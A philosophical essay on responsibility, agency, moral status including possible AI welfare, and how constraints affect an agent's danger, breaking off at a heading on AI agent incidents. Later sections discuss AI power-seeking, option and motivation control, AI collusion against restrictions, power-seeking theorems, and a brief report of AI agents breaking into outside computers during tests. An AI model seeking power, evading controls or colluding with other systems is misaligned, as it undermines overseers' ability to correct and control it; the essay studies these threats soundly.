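Black needs some way of knowing what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If it twitches when he is about to spare the barn, then something else could have happened, because Jones could have twitched. Philosophers call this small alternative a "flicker" of freedom. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* replies that a twitch is at most a forerunner of a decision, and people are responsible for what they decide and do. This seems right, since it would be strange if Jones were to blame for arson only because his face might have twitched.

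Critics such as Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raise a stronger objection about how the sign is connected to the decision. If Jones is certain to decide to burn the barn when his face stays still, then something settled his decision before he made it. Many philosophers think nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier events made inevitable, so they will not agree that Jones is to blame. If a still face makes the decision only likely, Jones can still decide to spare the barn after Black has stopped watching for the sign, so he has an alternative.

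Frankfurt had pointed out that his example does not require determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature make every event inevitable. A decision takes time, and its early stages can lead to the later ones even if nothing made the early stages inevitable. Critics can still ask whether those early stages were up to Jones. Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to avoid the problem in 1998 by removing the sign. In their version, Black starts a process in the man's brain that will make him decide to commit the crime at a certain moment, unless he decides to do so by himself at that moment. He does decide by himself, and nothing made that inevitable. This example does not depend on Black's predicting anything, though it is not obvious that two such processes could run side by side in one brain without affecting each other.

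The dispute is partly about what "could have done otherwise" means. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* notes that people with different theories of free will can each say that Jones, before Black enters the story, could have done otherwise by their own standards. Once Black is involved, Jones could still have done otherwise in the sense of having the general ability to leave a barn alone, but not in the sense of having the option, because Black would have stopped him. The example is therefore better evidence that blame does not require options than that it does not require abilities.

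We can accept Frankfurt's claim that responsibility need not involve control without deciding whether determinism is compatible with responsibility. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt, though they would then need some other reason for thinking so.

Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that such examples do not make sense. They require a device that could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid performing, and she argues that this is inconsistent with what it is to act. If she is right, Black could make Jones's arm strike the match, but the result would not be Jones's action. Jones could then have avoided acting, although he could not have prevented the fire. Frankfurt accepted that it was in a way up to Jones whether he acted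 on his own.

This is a problem for the reach view. Giddens held that an event is a person's doing only if he could have acted differently at any stage. The barn would have burned whatever Jones decided, yet he burned it, for his own reasons. A defender of the reach view can reply that Jones still determined whether the fire came from him or from Black. But that is a much smaller power than affecting what happens to the barn.

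### Fair opportunity

Jones's situation is very unusual. When real people say that they had no choice, they usually mean that this is why they acted. David Brink and Dana Nelkin have an account of responsibility that covers these more ordinary excuses. They argue that we can fairly blame or punish someone only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, an idea they take from H. L. A. Hart. This opportunity has two parts:

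- *Normative competence* is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to control oneself accordingly. Young children and people with severe psychosis may lack it.
- *Situational control* is the opportunity to use that competence without improper interference. Someone acting under a serious threat may lack it.

The account is based on the excuses that criminal courts accept. Insanity and immaturity concern a person's competence, while duress concerns their situation. Problems with either can come in degrees, so a person can be partly excused.

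If situational control means that nothing actually gets in the way of using one's judgement, Jones had it, because Black did not interfere with his thinking or actions. On that reading, Jones is not a counterexample, even though Black left him no opportunity to avoid burning the barn.

In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) argues that Brink's account of competence cannot explain why it matters whether someone knew that an act was wrong. A person may be capable of understanding a moral reason that she has never come across. Brink could say that she had a fair opportunity to find out, but she may still seem less blameworthy than someone who knew the act was wrong and did it anyway. If so, blame depends on what an agent knows as well as on her competence and situation.

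### What duress does

A clerk who opens a safe because someone is pointing a gun at her child may be thinking clearly. She knows that the money isn't hers, weighs its loss against her child's death, and avoids sudden movements as she opens the safe. We would blame her if she had opened it for a share of the money, even though she would have been no more competent, so the difference in blame comes only from her situation.

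Some lawyers think people in her position do nothing wrong, because losing the money is much less bad than losing a child. That would give her a *justification*, meaning the act was not wrong, rather than an *excuse*, meaning it was wrong but she is not to blame. Duress can also work as an excuse. Suppose a gang threatens to break a man's hand unless he tells them where a witness lives. He tells them, and they beat the witness badly. Many people would say he did wrong but is much less to blame than someone who sold the address.

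His excuse depends on how bad refusing would be, not on how many options he has. If the gang had threatened to scratch his car instead, he would still have had two options, to tell them or to refuse, but a much worse excuse. Corrado, writing in the *San Diego Law Review*, says that the more unpleasant a person's alternatives are, the less responsible she is, or at least the less inclined we are to punish her. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, the test is whether "a person of reasonable firmness" could have resisted the threat. This test is partly about what we can reasonably demand of people, which is separate from how well they can think and act.

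Threats can also affect competence. In Frankfurt's example, Jones might be so terrified that he can think of nothing but the penalty. We might then excuse him because he had temporarily lost control of himself. When someone pleads duress, we need to know whether the threat disabled her judgement, forced her to choose between terrible options, or both.

This is why someone can be less blameworthy without being less of an agent. If a woman is less blameworthy because refusing would have led to her child's death, we have no reason to think she lacks any of the capacities that make up agency. She does lack some of them if she is less blameworthy because she cannot understand what she is doing.

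Cases of praise help show why less blame does not imply less agency. A prisoner who gives half of her small bread ration to a sick cellmate deserves more praise than someone who gives away half a loaf from a full cupboard. If less blame meant less agency, it would be natural to infer that more praise meant more agency. Hardship would then make the prisoner less of an agent when she stole bread and more of one when she shared it. A simpler explanation is that her circumstances affect how much we can reasonably ask of her, which affects both blame and praise. The same explanation applies to people in Hirji's double binds.

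### What gives a being moral status?

A being has *moral status* if it matters for its own sake, so that we can owe it something directly. We may have a duty not to burn a painting, but we owe that duty to the people who own or enjoy it. A being can have moral status without being open to blame. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. We cannot blame the bear, because it cannot follow moral rules, but it would be wrong to torture it for fun.

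The bear can suffer, and many philosophers think this is what matters. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. According to *sentientism*, the starting point of *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues that sentience is enough because suffering is against the interests of any being that can feel it, and we owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where we can. Whether sentience is also necessary is more controversial.

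Agency could matter for moral status in two ways. It might be evidence of sentience. Agents tend to evaluate what they do and what happens to them, so a conscious agent would probably have experiences that feel good or bad, as *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* suggests. Or agency might give a being moral status even if the being feels nothing.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, take this possibility seriously. They set aside the simple kind of agency that a thermostat might have and consider what they call *robust agency*, which has three levels:

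- *Intentional agency* is the ability to pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A being with desires may be better off when they are satisfied, even if it never feels the difference. Some philosophers think that we can harm dead people in this way, for example by breaking a promise to them.
- *Reflective agency* adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own desires. Such a being can care about what kind of agent it is and how others treat it.
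- *Rational agency* adds the ability to ask whether one's attitudes and actions are justified, and to adopt principles. Rational agents can make agreements with one another, and Kant thought that they deserve respect.

Long and colleagues claim only that there is a realistic chance that robust agency is enough for moral status and that some AI systems will soon have such agency. They admit that robust agency is a more controversial basis for moral status than consciousness, but they think it is very plausible that a being with both would matter morally.

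Later work is divided over whether agency gives an agent moral status. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) treats agency and desire as possible grounds for the moral status of an imagined AI called Antony, even if he is not conscious. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) denies that minimal agency necessarily confers moral status, and holds that it matters whether an agent has preferences, interests or values.

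Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2025 that some AI agents could have wellbeing without consciousness. They imagined a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, and is then given a single unchanging experience of plain white. It would be odd if satisfying its desires then began to benefit it, so they doubted that wellbeing requires consciousness. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that the white experience is unrelated to what the being wants. If it felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted, we would think its life was going better. He adds that a plant can be healthy or unhealthy without having any welfare.

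Veit is right that the example uses the wrong kind of experience. But that does not show that desires can matter only to a being that feels something, and the main disagreement is still over whether this is true.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's idea of a citizen. On this view, a person is a being that can understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and can form, revise and pursue its own idea of a good life. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own. They do not think any present system has these capacities.

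### The jailer argument

These views disagree about feelings, but none of them makes moral status depend on how many options a being has. They are right not to, because a prisoner matters just as much after her jailer locks her door. If her moral status depended on her options, he could reduce what he owes her by locking her in.

The argument does not refute the reach view, because someone could say that the prisoner has less agency in the cell but that her moral status depends on something else, such as her capacity to suffer. But they cannot plausibly say both that agency includes having options and that moral status rises and falls with agency.

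Even if moral status required only some power to affect the world, which a prisoner in a cell still has, her jailer could take away her status with a drug that left her awake but completely paralysed. The patient who answered Monti's questions from inside a brain scanner would also have lacked moral status until the researchers found a way to read his answers.

A better objection is that a jailer can damage capacities too. If he injured the prisoner's brain so badly that she could never think or feel again, she would lose whatever gives her moral status on most of the views above. We can accept this, because he would have destroyed what was important about her, whereas a lock changes only her surroundings. Some definitions of moral status include this difference. Dung, for example, says that we have obligations to a being with moral status because of its intrinsic properties, and being locked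 in is not an intrinsic property.

### Captive animals

If the lock leaves the prisoner's agency and moral status as they were, defenders of the capacity view have to explain what is wrong with locking her up. Work on captive animals suggests an answer. In 2018, the philosopher Nicolas Delon argued that we deprive many animals of opportunities to use their agency in ways that could give their lives meaning. A caged tiger has the same moral status as a wild one, but the cage harms it by leaving it few chances to use its abilities.

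In 2019 Marek Špinka, who studies animal behaviour, distinguished four levels of agency. An animal may just react to what happens, act to get something it wants now, explore and practise so that it can cope better later, or pursue long-term plans. A keeper who fills the food bowl every morning satisfies the animal's immediate wants but may leave it nothing to explore or learn.

Some animals seem to want more than the results of their actions. In 1963, Glen Jensen reported that rats would press a lever for food even with a dish of free food in the cage. They may have been learning where else to find food in case the dish ran out. If so, they were using a kind of agency that eating from a full dish doesn't require.

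Confinement can be worse for a more capable animal because it may lose more when it has no chance to use its abilities. However, the harm might consist only of boredom and frustration. Suppose a drug could make a caged tiger perfectly content. A sentientist could then say that the cage no longer harms the tiger, except by keeping it from greater pleasures. Someone who thinks that using one's agency is good in itself would say that the tiger is still missing something.

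### Beings that never had options

The jailer argument concerns someone who had options and lost them. A being that never had options may never have developed the capacity to act. If so, its moral status can't rest on agency, though it may still be able to suffer.

Animals born in captivity can still want something after a long lack of opportunity to have it. In 2001, Georgia Mason and colleagues studied mink, a species that fur farmers had bred in cages for many generations. They let the mink push open weighted doors to reach various extras, including a pool of water. The mink worked hardest for the pool, and when shut out of it for a day, they showed signs of stress similar to those they showed when they went without food. But these mink had already used the pool, so the experiment does not show that mink miss a pool they have never seen.

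Never having an option and losing one can therefore be different harms, and a being that never had an option might not be harmed at all. This doesn't mean the being has a lower moral status. Veit imagines that scientists copy a human being, keep the copy unconscious for five years and then kill it. The copy never has an experience or an option. Veit thinks it is still the kind of being that can have welfare, though its welfare is zero. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this view gives up the idea behind requiring consciousness for welfare, since the copy is never conscious.

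If Veit is right, a being can have moral status because of a capacity it has never used. The copy could think and plan as soon as it woke up, while a person who grew up without any chance to act might not be able to. The copy's moral status depends on whether it has the capacity, and its history matters only because it helps explain how the capacity got there.

### The text-only model

A chat model whose operators have given it no tools cannot call an ambulance when a user writes that his father has collapsed. Even if the model were the kind of thing we could blame, we could not blame it for that, any more than we could blame the man with the dead phone. But it could tell the user to call an ambulance, and its lack of tools would not excuse giving him dangerous advice instead.

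Whether we could blame an AI system for anything depends on its competence. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) argues that a being can have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. Formosa and colleagues think that a future system without consciousness might have a limited kind of moral agency but no moral status, in which case we might be able to blame it but could not wrong it.

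The jailer argument also applies to the model. Its operators could not take away any moral status it had by disconnecting it from an email account and a means of payment, nor could they give it moral status by connecting it to them. So the fact that a model can only write text is not a reason to think it lacks moral status.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not consider a model by itself a candidate for personhood, because they think a person needs memory, stable dispositions and lasting commitments. The software around a model might supply these. Operators who add a lasting memory may therefore be helping to create something that could be a person, whereas adding a payment tool only gives the model another thing to do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that a model that ran for only a few minutes could still be sentient, so these requirements do not apply to every kind of moral status.

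It is harder to say whether a model could be harmed by never having tools. If satisfying a desire is good for a being even when it feels nothing, a model that wants tools might be worse off without them. On Veit's view, the model would also have to be sentient to be harmed. Giving a model tools and seeing whether it uses them, as Mason and colleagues did with mink and a pool, may provide only weak evidence that it wants them. A mink that pushes open a heavy door spends effort to get what it wants, but a model that buys a cinema ticket because a user asked for one may give up nothing.

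## Does limiting an agent's options make it less dangerous?

A prison governor has to judge how likely a prisoner is to hurt someone, and how badly. He can do this without deciding whether being locked in a cell makes her less of an agent. Locking the door reduces the danger, but by how much depends partly on how able she is to get past the lock.

### A calculation with three factors

An agent can choose to do harm only if a harmful option is open to it. The harm we should expect on one occasion is therefore

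chance that the option is open × chance that the agent would take it × damage if it does.

A constraint such as a lock makes it less likely that an agent can do something harmful. How likely the agent is to do it when given the chance depends on its disposition, which the lock doesn't change.

Suppose a cashier would empty an unlocked safe one time in five, and the lock fails on 1 per cent of occasions. The chance of a theft on each occasion is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so if the safe holds £10,000, the expected loss is £20. A second cashier is just as dishonest but also looks for ways around the lock. He notices when the manager leaves the key on her desk, and he tries her birthday as the code. If this raises the failure rate to 20 per cent, the chance of a theft is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the expected loss is £400. The risk is twenty times as high, although the lock and the degree of dishonesty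 are the same.

The reliability of a barrier depends on the abilities of the agent it restricts. A cupboard latch that keeps out a one-year-old may not keep out a four-year-old, so we cannot give its failure rate without saying which child we mean.

Average failure rates can mislead for the same reason. Suppose one cashier in five would always steal given the chance, and only those cashiers look for gaps. The lock fails 20 per cent of the time with them and 1 per cent of the time with everyone else. An owner who recorded every failure would find an average rate of

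(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.048.

If she multiplied this by the one in five who would steal, she would put the chance of a theft at about 0.01. The true figure is 0.04, because the lock fails most often with those who would steal.

It would also be a mistake for the governor to lower his estimate of the woman's willingness to hurt someone on the grounds that being locked in a cell makes her "less of an agent", as someone who holds the reach view may say. That would count the lock twice, because his calculation already includes it as a lower chance that harmful options are open to her.

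Being constrained is different from lacking the capacities for agency. A lock holds something that cannot plan more reliably, because it cannot look for gaps. The woman in the cell can still plan, so she can look for a way past the lock. Similarly, when guards forbade American prisoners in Vietnam to talk, the prisoners communicated by knocking on the walls.

### When would an AI system seek power?

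The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is interested in AI systems that "go rogue", meaning that they try to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended. He describes three sets of conditions for this:

- *Agency.* The system can make plans, compare them and carry them out, and its behaviour on this occasion comes from such planning. It keeps to a plan for long enough to finish it, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
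- *Motivation.* The system cares at least a little about bringing about some outcome in the world. It also cares over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, breaking into other computers for more processing power may take too long to be worthwhile.
- *Incentives.* Given its options and everything it cares about, going rogue is the best choice from the system's point of view.

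An agent's options affect how dangerous it is only by changing its incentives. If operators disconnect a model from its tools, it may plan as well as before and care about the same outcomes, but going rogue can become a bad choice for it.

Carlsmith thinks people often treat a system's incentives to seek power too vaguely. Power is useful for many goals, so a system may have some reason to seek it, but it will do so only if that reason outweighs all the others. He simplifies the decision to a comparison between the system's best rogue option and its best alternative. The comparison depends on how likely the system is to succeed, what it would gain, what it would have to do along the way, and how bad failure would be.

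He illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. She would also have to lie and steal, which she may dislike, and the police might catch her. Her alternative is to keep doing her job.

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Suppose she values her job at 10 points, the money at 100 and failure at −80, and the lying and stealing cost her 30 points whether or not she succeeds. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth

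(0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80) − 30 = −20.

This is less than 10, so she stays honest. She would steal only if she thought her chance of success was above two in three.

An agent decides whether to act based on its own estimate of its chance of success. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that a system trying to take over would see a realistic chance of success and would be roughly right about its chances. If an agent overestimates its chances, it may try despite a barrier that then stops it. An agent that underestimates them may not try, even though it could have succeeded.

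### Shaping motives and shaping options

The employer can make theft less attractive by changing the employee's options. If she could steal only enough to be worth 50 points, she would need a chance of success above 92 per cent for theft to be worthwhile. The employer could also hire someone with stronger scruples. An employee who disliked lying and stealing by 100 points would not steal even if she were certain to succeed.

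Carlsmith calls these two approaches *option control* and *motivation control*. He thinks ordinary safety relies on both. We make crime difficult and unlikely to succeed, and we teach children that it is wrong. Most people could probably rob a local chemist's shop with some chance of getting away with it, but they don't, partly because it would be risky and partly because they don't want to be robbers. We have never had to make crime impossible, or to find people we could trust with unlimited power.

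He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on two extremes, the hope for a system that would be safe whatever power it had and the hope for barriers that would hold however bad its motives were. He expects combinations of good motives and barriers to remain useful, although he accepts that AI systems much more capable than people could upset the usual balance between them.

Neither limiting a system's options nor shaping its motives can easily make it safe on its own if we also want to use it. Keeping the system in a sealed box would remove most of its options, but also most of its value. If it is to run a company, it has to be able to spend money and make agreements. It also can't be averse to every kind of power, since a growing company gains some. A useful system will therefore have options it could misuse, so its motives will matter.

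Strong barriers may also be hard to build for a very capable agent. Carlsmith thinks that heavily restricting a superintelligent system would probably take about as much intelligence as the system itself has. If people got that intelligence from other AI agents, they would be relying on those agents not to collude with the system. But people and simpler AI systems without long-term aims could do some of the work, and defending may be easier than attacking in some areas.

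### Why fewer options can mean less risk

Constraints can still make an agent less dangerous. Suppose an agent could do harm in ten ways, each open 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least one will be open about 9.6 per cent of the time. Permanently closing nine lowers the figure to 1 per cent, provided the remaining way becomes no easier.

Constraints can also limit the damage an agent can do. A cashier cannot steal £10,000 from a till that holds £500, however dishonest they are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that identical AI models can carry different risks because they have different access. A model that can read a database but not write to it cannot directly alter the records. The paper adds that the benefit of restricting access depends on which other channels remain, whether anyone can enforce the restriction, and whether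 people or connected systems offer a way round it.

We can apply this discount without knowing the agent's motives. If the owner of the safe does not know whether her cashier is honest, she can assume that he will steal whenever he can. With a lock that fails on 1 per cent of occasions, her expected loss is still at most £100 per occasion. But she has to know that 1 per cent is the right figure for someone with his abilities, which may be as hard to find out as whether he is honest.

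Fewer options can also make ordinary scruples more effective. Suppose an agent is willing to gain power but will not lie to get it. If every route to power involves lying, it will take none of them, but if it has a hundred routes, one may involve no lying. Carlsmith makes this point about a system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that its scruples allowed. To choose takeover, it would then only need to prefer having taken over to its best alternative. He thinks much of the classic argument for AI takeover assumes a system in this position, and that the argument is much harder to make without that assumption.

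But removing options does not always reduce risk, because it matters which options are removed. The employee who might steal compares the theft with keeping her job. If her employer made the job so miserable that she valued it at −20 points rather than 10, she would steal whenever her chance of success was above one in two. If the job were better, she would need a higher chance of success. Similarly, a prisoner with nothing to lose has fewer options than one who is hoping for a visit from her daughter, but may be more dangerous.

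### When people supply the goals

Carlsmith's conditions concern AI systems that seek power for themselves. A system that meets none of them can still do great harm if people supply the goals and the planning. Stuxnet, a computer program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Its makers had chosen the target, studied the machinery and worked out how to reach it. The program had no goals of its own and could not have chosen a different target.

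As Sienicki and Sienicki say, misuse can begin with a system that is working exactly as intended. Suppose a model will help with any request but never starts anything by itself, and one user in 10,000 would use it to do serious harm. With a million users, about 100 would do so. The model itself might never choose to do harm, but a calculation of the risk should use the users' willingness to do harm rather than the model's.

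The harm may still come from an agent, because the user and the model together have goals, plans and the means to carry them out. But we would learn little about the danger by scoring the model's agency alone, since the user contributes the missing parts. Who contributes them also matters in practice, because the law can deter a person, and one person can closely direct only so many systems at once. A system that chose its own targets might not have either limit.

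Agency can also reduce risk. A surgeon who plans carefully and adapts when something goes wrong is safer than one who follows a fixed routine. The same abilities would make her more dangerous only if she wanted to hurt her patients.

Sienicki and Sienicki consider an autonomous system's capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic skill, but they do not treat these as a checklist for every kind of harm. They warn that multiplying such factors in a single formula would hide important differences between the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Their warning also applies to the three-factor calculation, which suits harms that somebody chooses. If a program pays the same invoice twice because of a fault, there is no willingness to estimate, so we need to know how often the fault occurs.

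### Harm through words

A gang leader in prison cannot leave her cell or touch a weapon, but she can have someone killed by writing a letter. A model that produces only text is similar in some ways. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations.

A system can hurt many people without wanting anything. Suppose a model answers ten million questions a day and recommends a dangerous dose of medicine once in every 100,000 answers. If one reader in ten follows that advice, ten people a day take a dangerous dose. The model still has no efficacy in Dung's sense, so its efficacy score would be a poor guide to how many people are hurt.

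Requiring a person to act still provides some protection. A reader may notice that a dose looks too high or ask a pharmacist, and a gang member may refuse the order. But people won't always notice a mistake or refuse, and a persuasive writer will get more of them to act than a clumsy one, so a text-only restriction gives less protection against a more capable model. It also gives less protection when readers are tired, hurried or used to the model being right.

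### What the theorems about power-seeking leave open

If nearly every capable agent wanted more power, we would have to assume that constrained agents would look for ways around their constraints. Some people have taken mathematical results by Turner and colleagues to show something close to this. Turner and colleagues defined POWER as an agent's average ability to reach its goals, and they proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does best by keeping its options open. A system that has been shut down stays shut down, so their results suggest that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

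Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems are a long way from showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. He distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

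Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, to show that an AI system would seize power, we would have to show that it didn't care enough about anything else to hold back.

Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from what "most" reward functions favour. A passer-by could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these acts at random, most of the results would favour something other than helping. That does not make a decent passer-by likely to harm her, because a decent person's values are not random. Engineers do not choose rewards at random either, so we need to know how likely they are to choose badly. Choosing well may be difficult, but he says that showing this takes a separate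 argument.

Turner and colleagues' example has two rooms and a single shutdown state, which the agent can never leave. In another of his examples, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there.

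A sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down and treat the two alike, in which case we cannot predict its behaviour by counting states. Or it might prefer Dreamland, and people could then keep it harmless by sending it there. The example is a persuasive objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but not to every reason for expecting an agent to avoid shutdown. An agent with an unfinished task, for instance, may want to stay running to finish it.

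Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, extends the criticism to less formal arguments, some of which start from the claim that AI systems will have goals their makers did not intend. He replies that the size of the mistake matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have an unintended goal, but it would not need to take over the world.

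He also thinks language models understand morality well enough to avoid the crudest mistakes. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the plan as wrong. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

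In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. He notes that Thorstad's arguments mainly show a lack of support for the claim that AI systems will seek power, rather than establishing that they won't. Someone using the three-factor calculation therefore can't assume either that an agent would almost certainly take power if it could or that it almost certainly wouldn't.

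Tarsney models an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards, and he represents ignorance of its goals by drawing them at random. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever an agent wants. But he proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals.

Which of two plans is better for an agent can depend on whether it wants to reach a particular outcome or avoid one. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A safe plan lets the agent choose among three of them. A risky plan has a 50 per cent chance of letting it choose among all ten, and otherwise gives it one at random. If the agent wants just one of the ten and we don't know which, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting that outcome with the safe plan and a 55 per cent chance with the risky one. If it only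 wants to avoid one of the ten, the safe plan always succeeds, while the risky plan fails 5 per cent of the time.

We can more reliably predict that an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A plan that would let it choose any outcome is at least as good as the alternatives for almost any goal, provided the plan is likely to work and sacrifices little along the way. This fits Carlsmith's view that the classic argument works best for a system that could take over easily. When an agent has much less power within reach, we need to know more about its goals to predict whether it will try to get more.

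## What prisons, hospitals and AI incidents show about judging risk from confinement

One way to learn about an agent's goals is to watch how it behaves in confinement. Parole boards do this with prisoners, doctors with patients in secure hospitals, and AI companies with models in test environments. They all want to know what the agent would do if it had more options. Researchers can often find this out for prisoners and patients, because most prisoners and patients eventually leave.

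### Does conduct inside predict conduct outside?

Prisoners who behave badly are somewhat more likely to offend after release. Hausam, Lehmann and Dahle (2018), in *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism*, had officers in three treatment facilities in Berlin rate the behaviour of 272 sexual and violent offenders. The ratings fell into three groups: problems directed at other people, problems directed inwards, and good adjustment to prison life. The paper's abstract lists both kinds of problem, but not good adjustment, as predictors of violent reoffending.

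*A Person-Centered Approach to Prison Behavior Based on Officers’ Observations* cites several earlier studies in which misconduct in prison predicted reoffending. One likely reason is that age, criminal history and antisocial attitudes affect both. But Trulson and colleagues found only a weak link in a study of 1,804 violent offenders in juvenile institutions. They looked at several kinds of misconduct, including assaults on staff and possession of weapons, and only the total number of incidents was related to arrest after release.

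Studies of forensic hospitals, which treat offenders with mental disorders, have found something similar. *The curse of experiencing and committing violence as a criminal recidivism predictor* used the records of women who had been patients in such hospitals. Among 415 women with a substance use disorder, those who had been physically aggressive in hospital had about 2.5 times the odds of violent reoffending. The 95 per cent confidence interval began at 1.1, so the true difference could be very small.

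Even if the figure of 2.5 is right, good conduct may tell us little. Suppose a quarter of patients are aggressive in hospital, and 10 per cent of the others go on to commit a violent offence, which is odds of 1 to 9. The odds for the aggressive patients are then 2.5 to 9, or a chance of about 22 per cent, and the overall rate is about 13 per cent. Learning that a patient was aggressive raises our estimate from 13 per cent to 22, but learning that she behaved well lowers it only to 10, because most patients behave well, including most of those who later commit a violent offence.

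The same study found that these women tended to be violent in hospital more often than 110 patients with other severe mental disorders, but did not reoffend violently more often after leaving. A hospital that ranked the two groups by their conduct on the ward would have wrongly expected these women to be more dangerous outside.

*Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* suggests why this can happen. It found that violence on the ward was associated with psychotic symptoms, violent thoughts, unstable moods and a poor response to treatment. Violent reoffending was associated with antisocial behaviour in childhood, earlier convictions, poverty and refusal of treatment or supervision. A woman who attacks a nurse during a psychotic episode may therefore be safe once her medicine works, while a woman who is calm on the ward may offend again if she returns to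 the circumstances in which she first offended.

Close supervision can also make people with different histories behave alike. *Violence risk and mental disorders (VIORMED-2)* describes 139 patients in supervised residences in Italy, of whom 82 had a history of violence. Over a year, these 82 were not significantly more aggressive than the other 57. The researchers thought the available treatment and supervision explained this. A study of this size could miss a modest difference, but its results suggest that a quiet year in a supervised home is weak evidence of whether someone would be violent elsewhere.

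### What the records leave out

*Risk Factors for Interpersonal Violence in Prison*, a study of prisons in Northern Ireland, warns that official records tend to understate violence and depend partly on which incidents staff choose to write down. A prisoner's record may also depend on where in the prison they live. *Prison Misconduct and the Use of Alternative Resolutions by Correctional Officers* compared seven units of one prison over two years and found that misconduct charges per bed ranged from 0.43 in a therapeutic community to 1.35 in the worst unit. The units held different kinds of prisoner, so we cannot tell how much of the gap came from the prisoners and how much from the units.

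Comparing people before and after release is also hard because release seldom removes every constraint. *Patient outcomes following discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* combined 15 studies and estimated about 3.9 violent reoffences per 100 patients per year, although individual studies ranged from 0.3 to 8.4. Released prisoners reoffended more often than these patients, by a factor of 1.4 to 7.7 in British studies.

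*More symptoms, less crime*, a 2026 study of adolescents, says researchers widely credit such low rates to long treatment, gradual moves to less secure places and legally enforceable conditions after discharge. A man who must return to hospital if he stops taking his medicine has more options than he had on the ward, but fewer than his neighbours. His good behaviour at home is partly evidence that those conditions work.

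Hospitals also choose whom to release. If they keep their most aggressive patients longest, the patients they release will vary less in aggression than patients overall, which may make the link between conduct in hospital and reoffending look weaker than it is. We cannot observe what the patients who stayed would have done if released.

### Rating the same person inside and outside

Assessors can deal with some of these problems by asking separately about each setting. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* describes guidelines that professionals use in prisons, psychiatric hospitals and the community to judge and manage an adult's risk of violence. The guidelines cover twenty factors, of which ten concern the person's history, five concern recent matters such as symptoms and violent thoughts, and five concern problems that may arise in future. The assessor considers them all and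 then makes a judgement instead of adding up points.

The section on future problems in the *HCR V3 Rating Sheet* (2013) has boxes marked "In" and "Out", and the assessor ticks the one for the setting she has in mind. Its factors include the person's plans, living situation, support from others and ability to cope with stress. The answers may depend almost entirely on where the person will be.

Suppose a patient used to become violent when he drank with his brother. His living situation causes little concern while he is in hospital, where nurses give him his medicine and he has no alcohol, but it causes a great deal if he plans to move into his brother's flat. His history is the same in both cases, and his dispositions may be too. An assessor who gave him a single rating would either average the risks of two very different settings or use his calm behaviour on the ward to predict what might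 happen at the flat.

Prediction is still difficult, and the HCR-20 was only moderately accurate in the study of women with schizophrenia. But separate ratings prevent the common mistake of assuming that someone who behaves well inside will also behave well outside.

### Three incidents with AI agents

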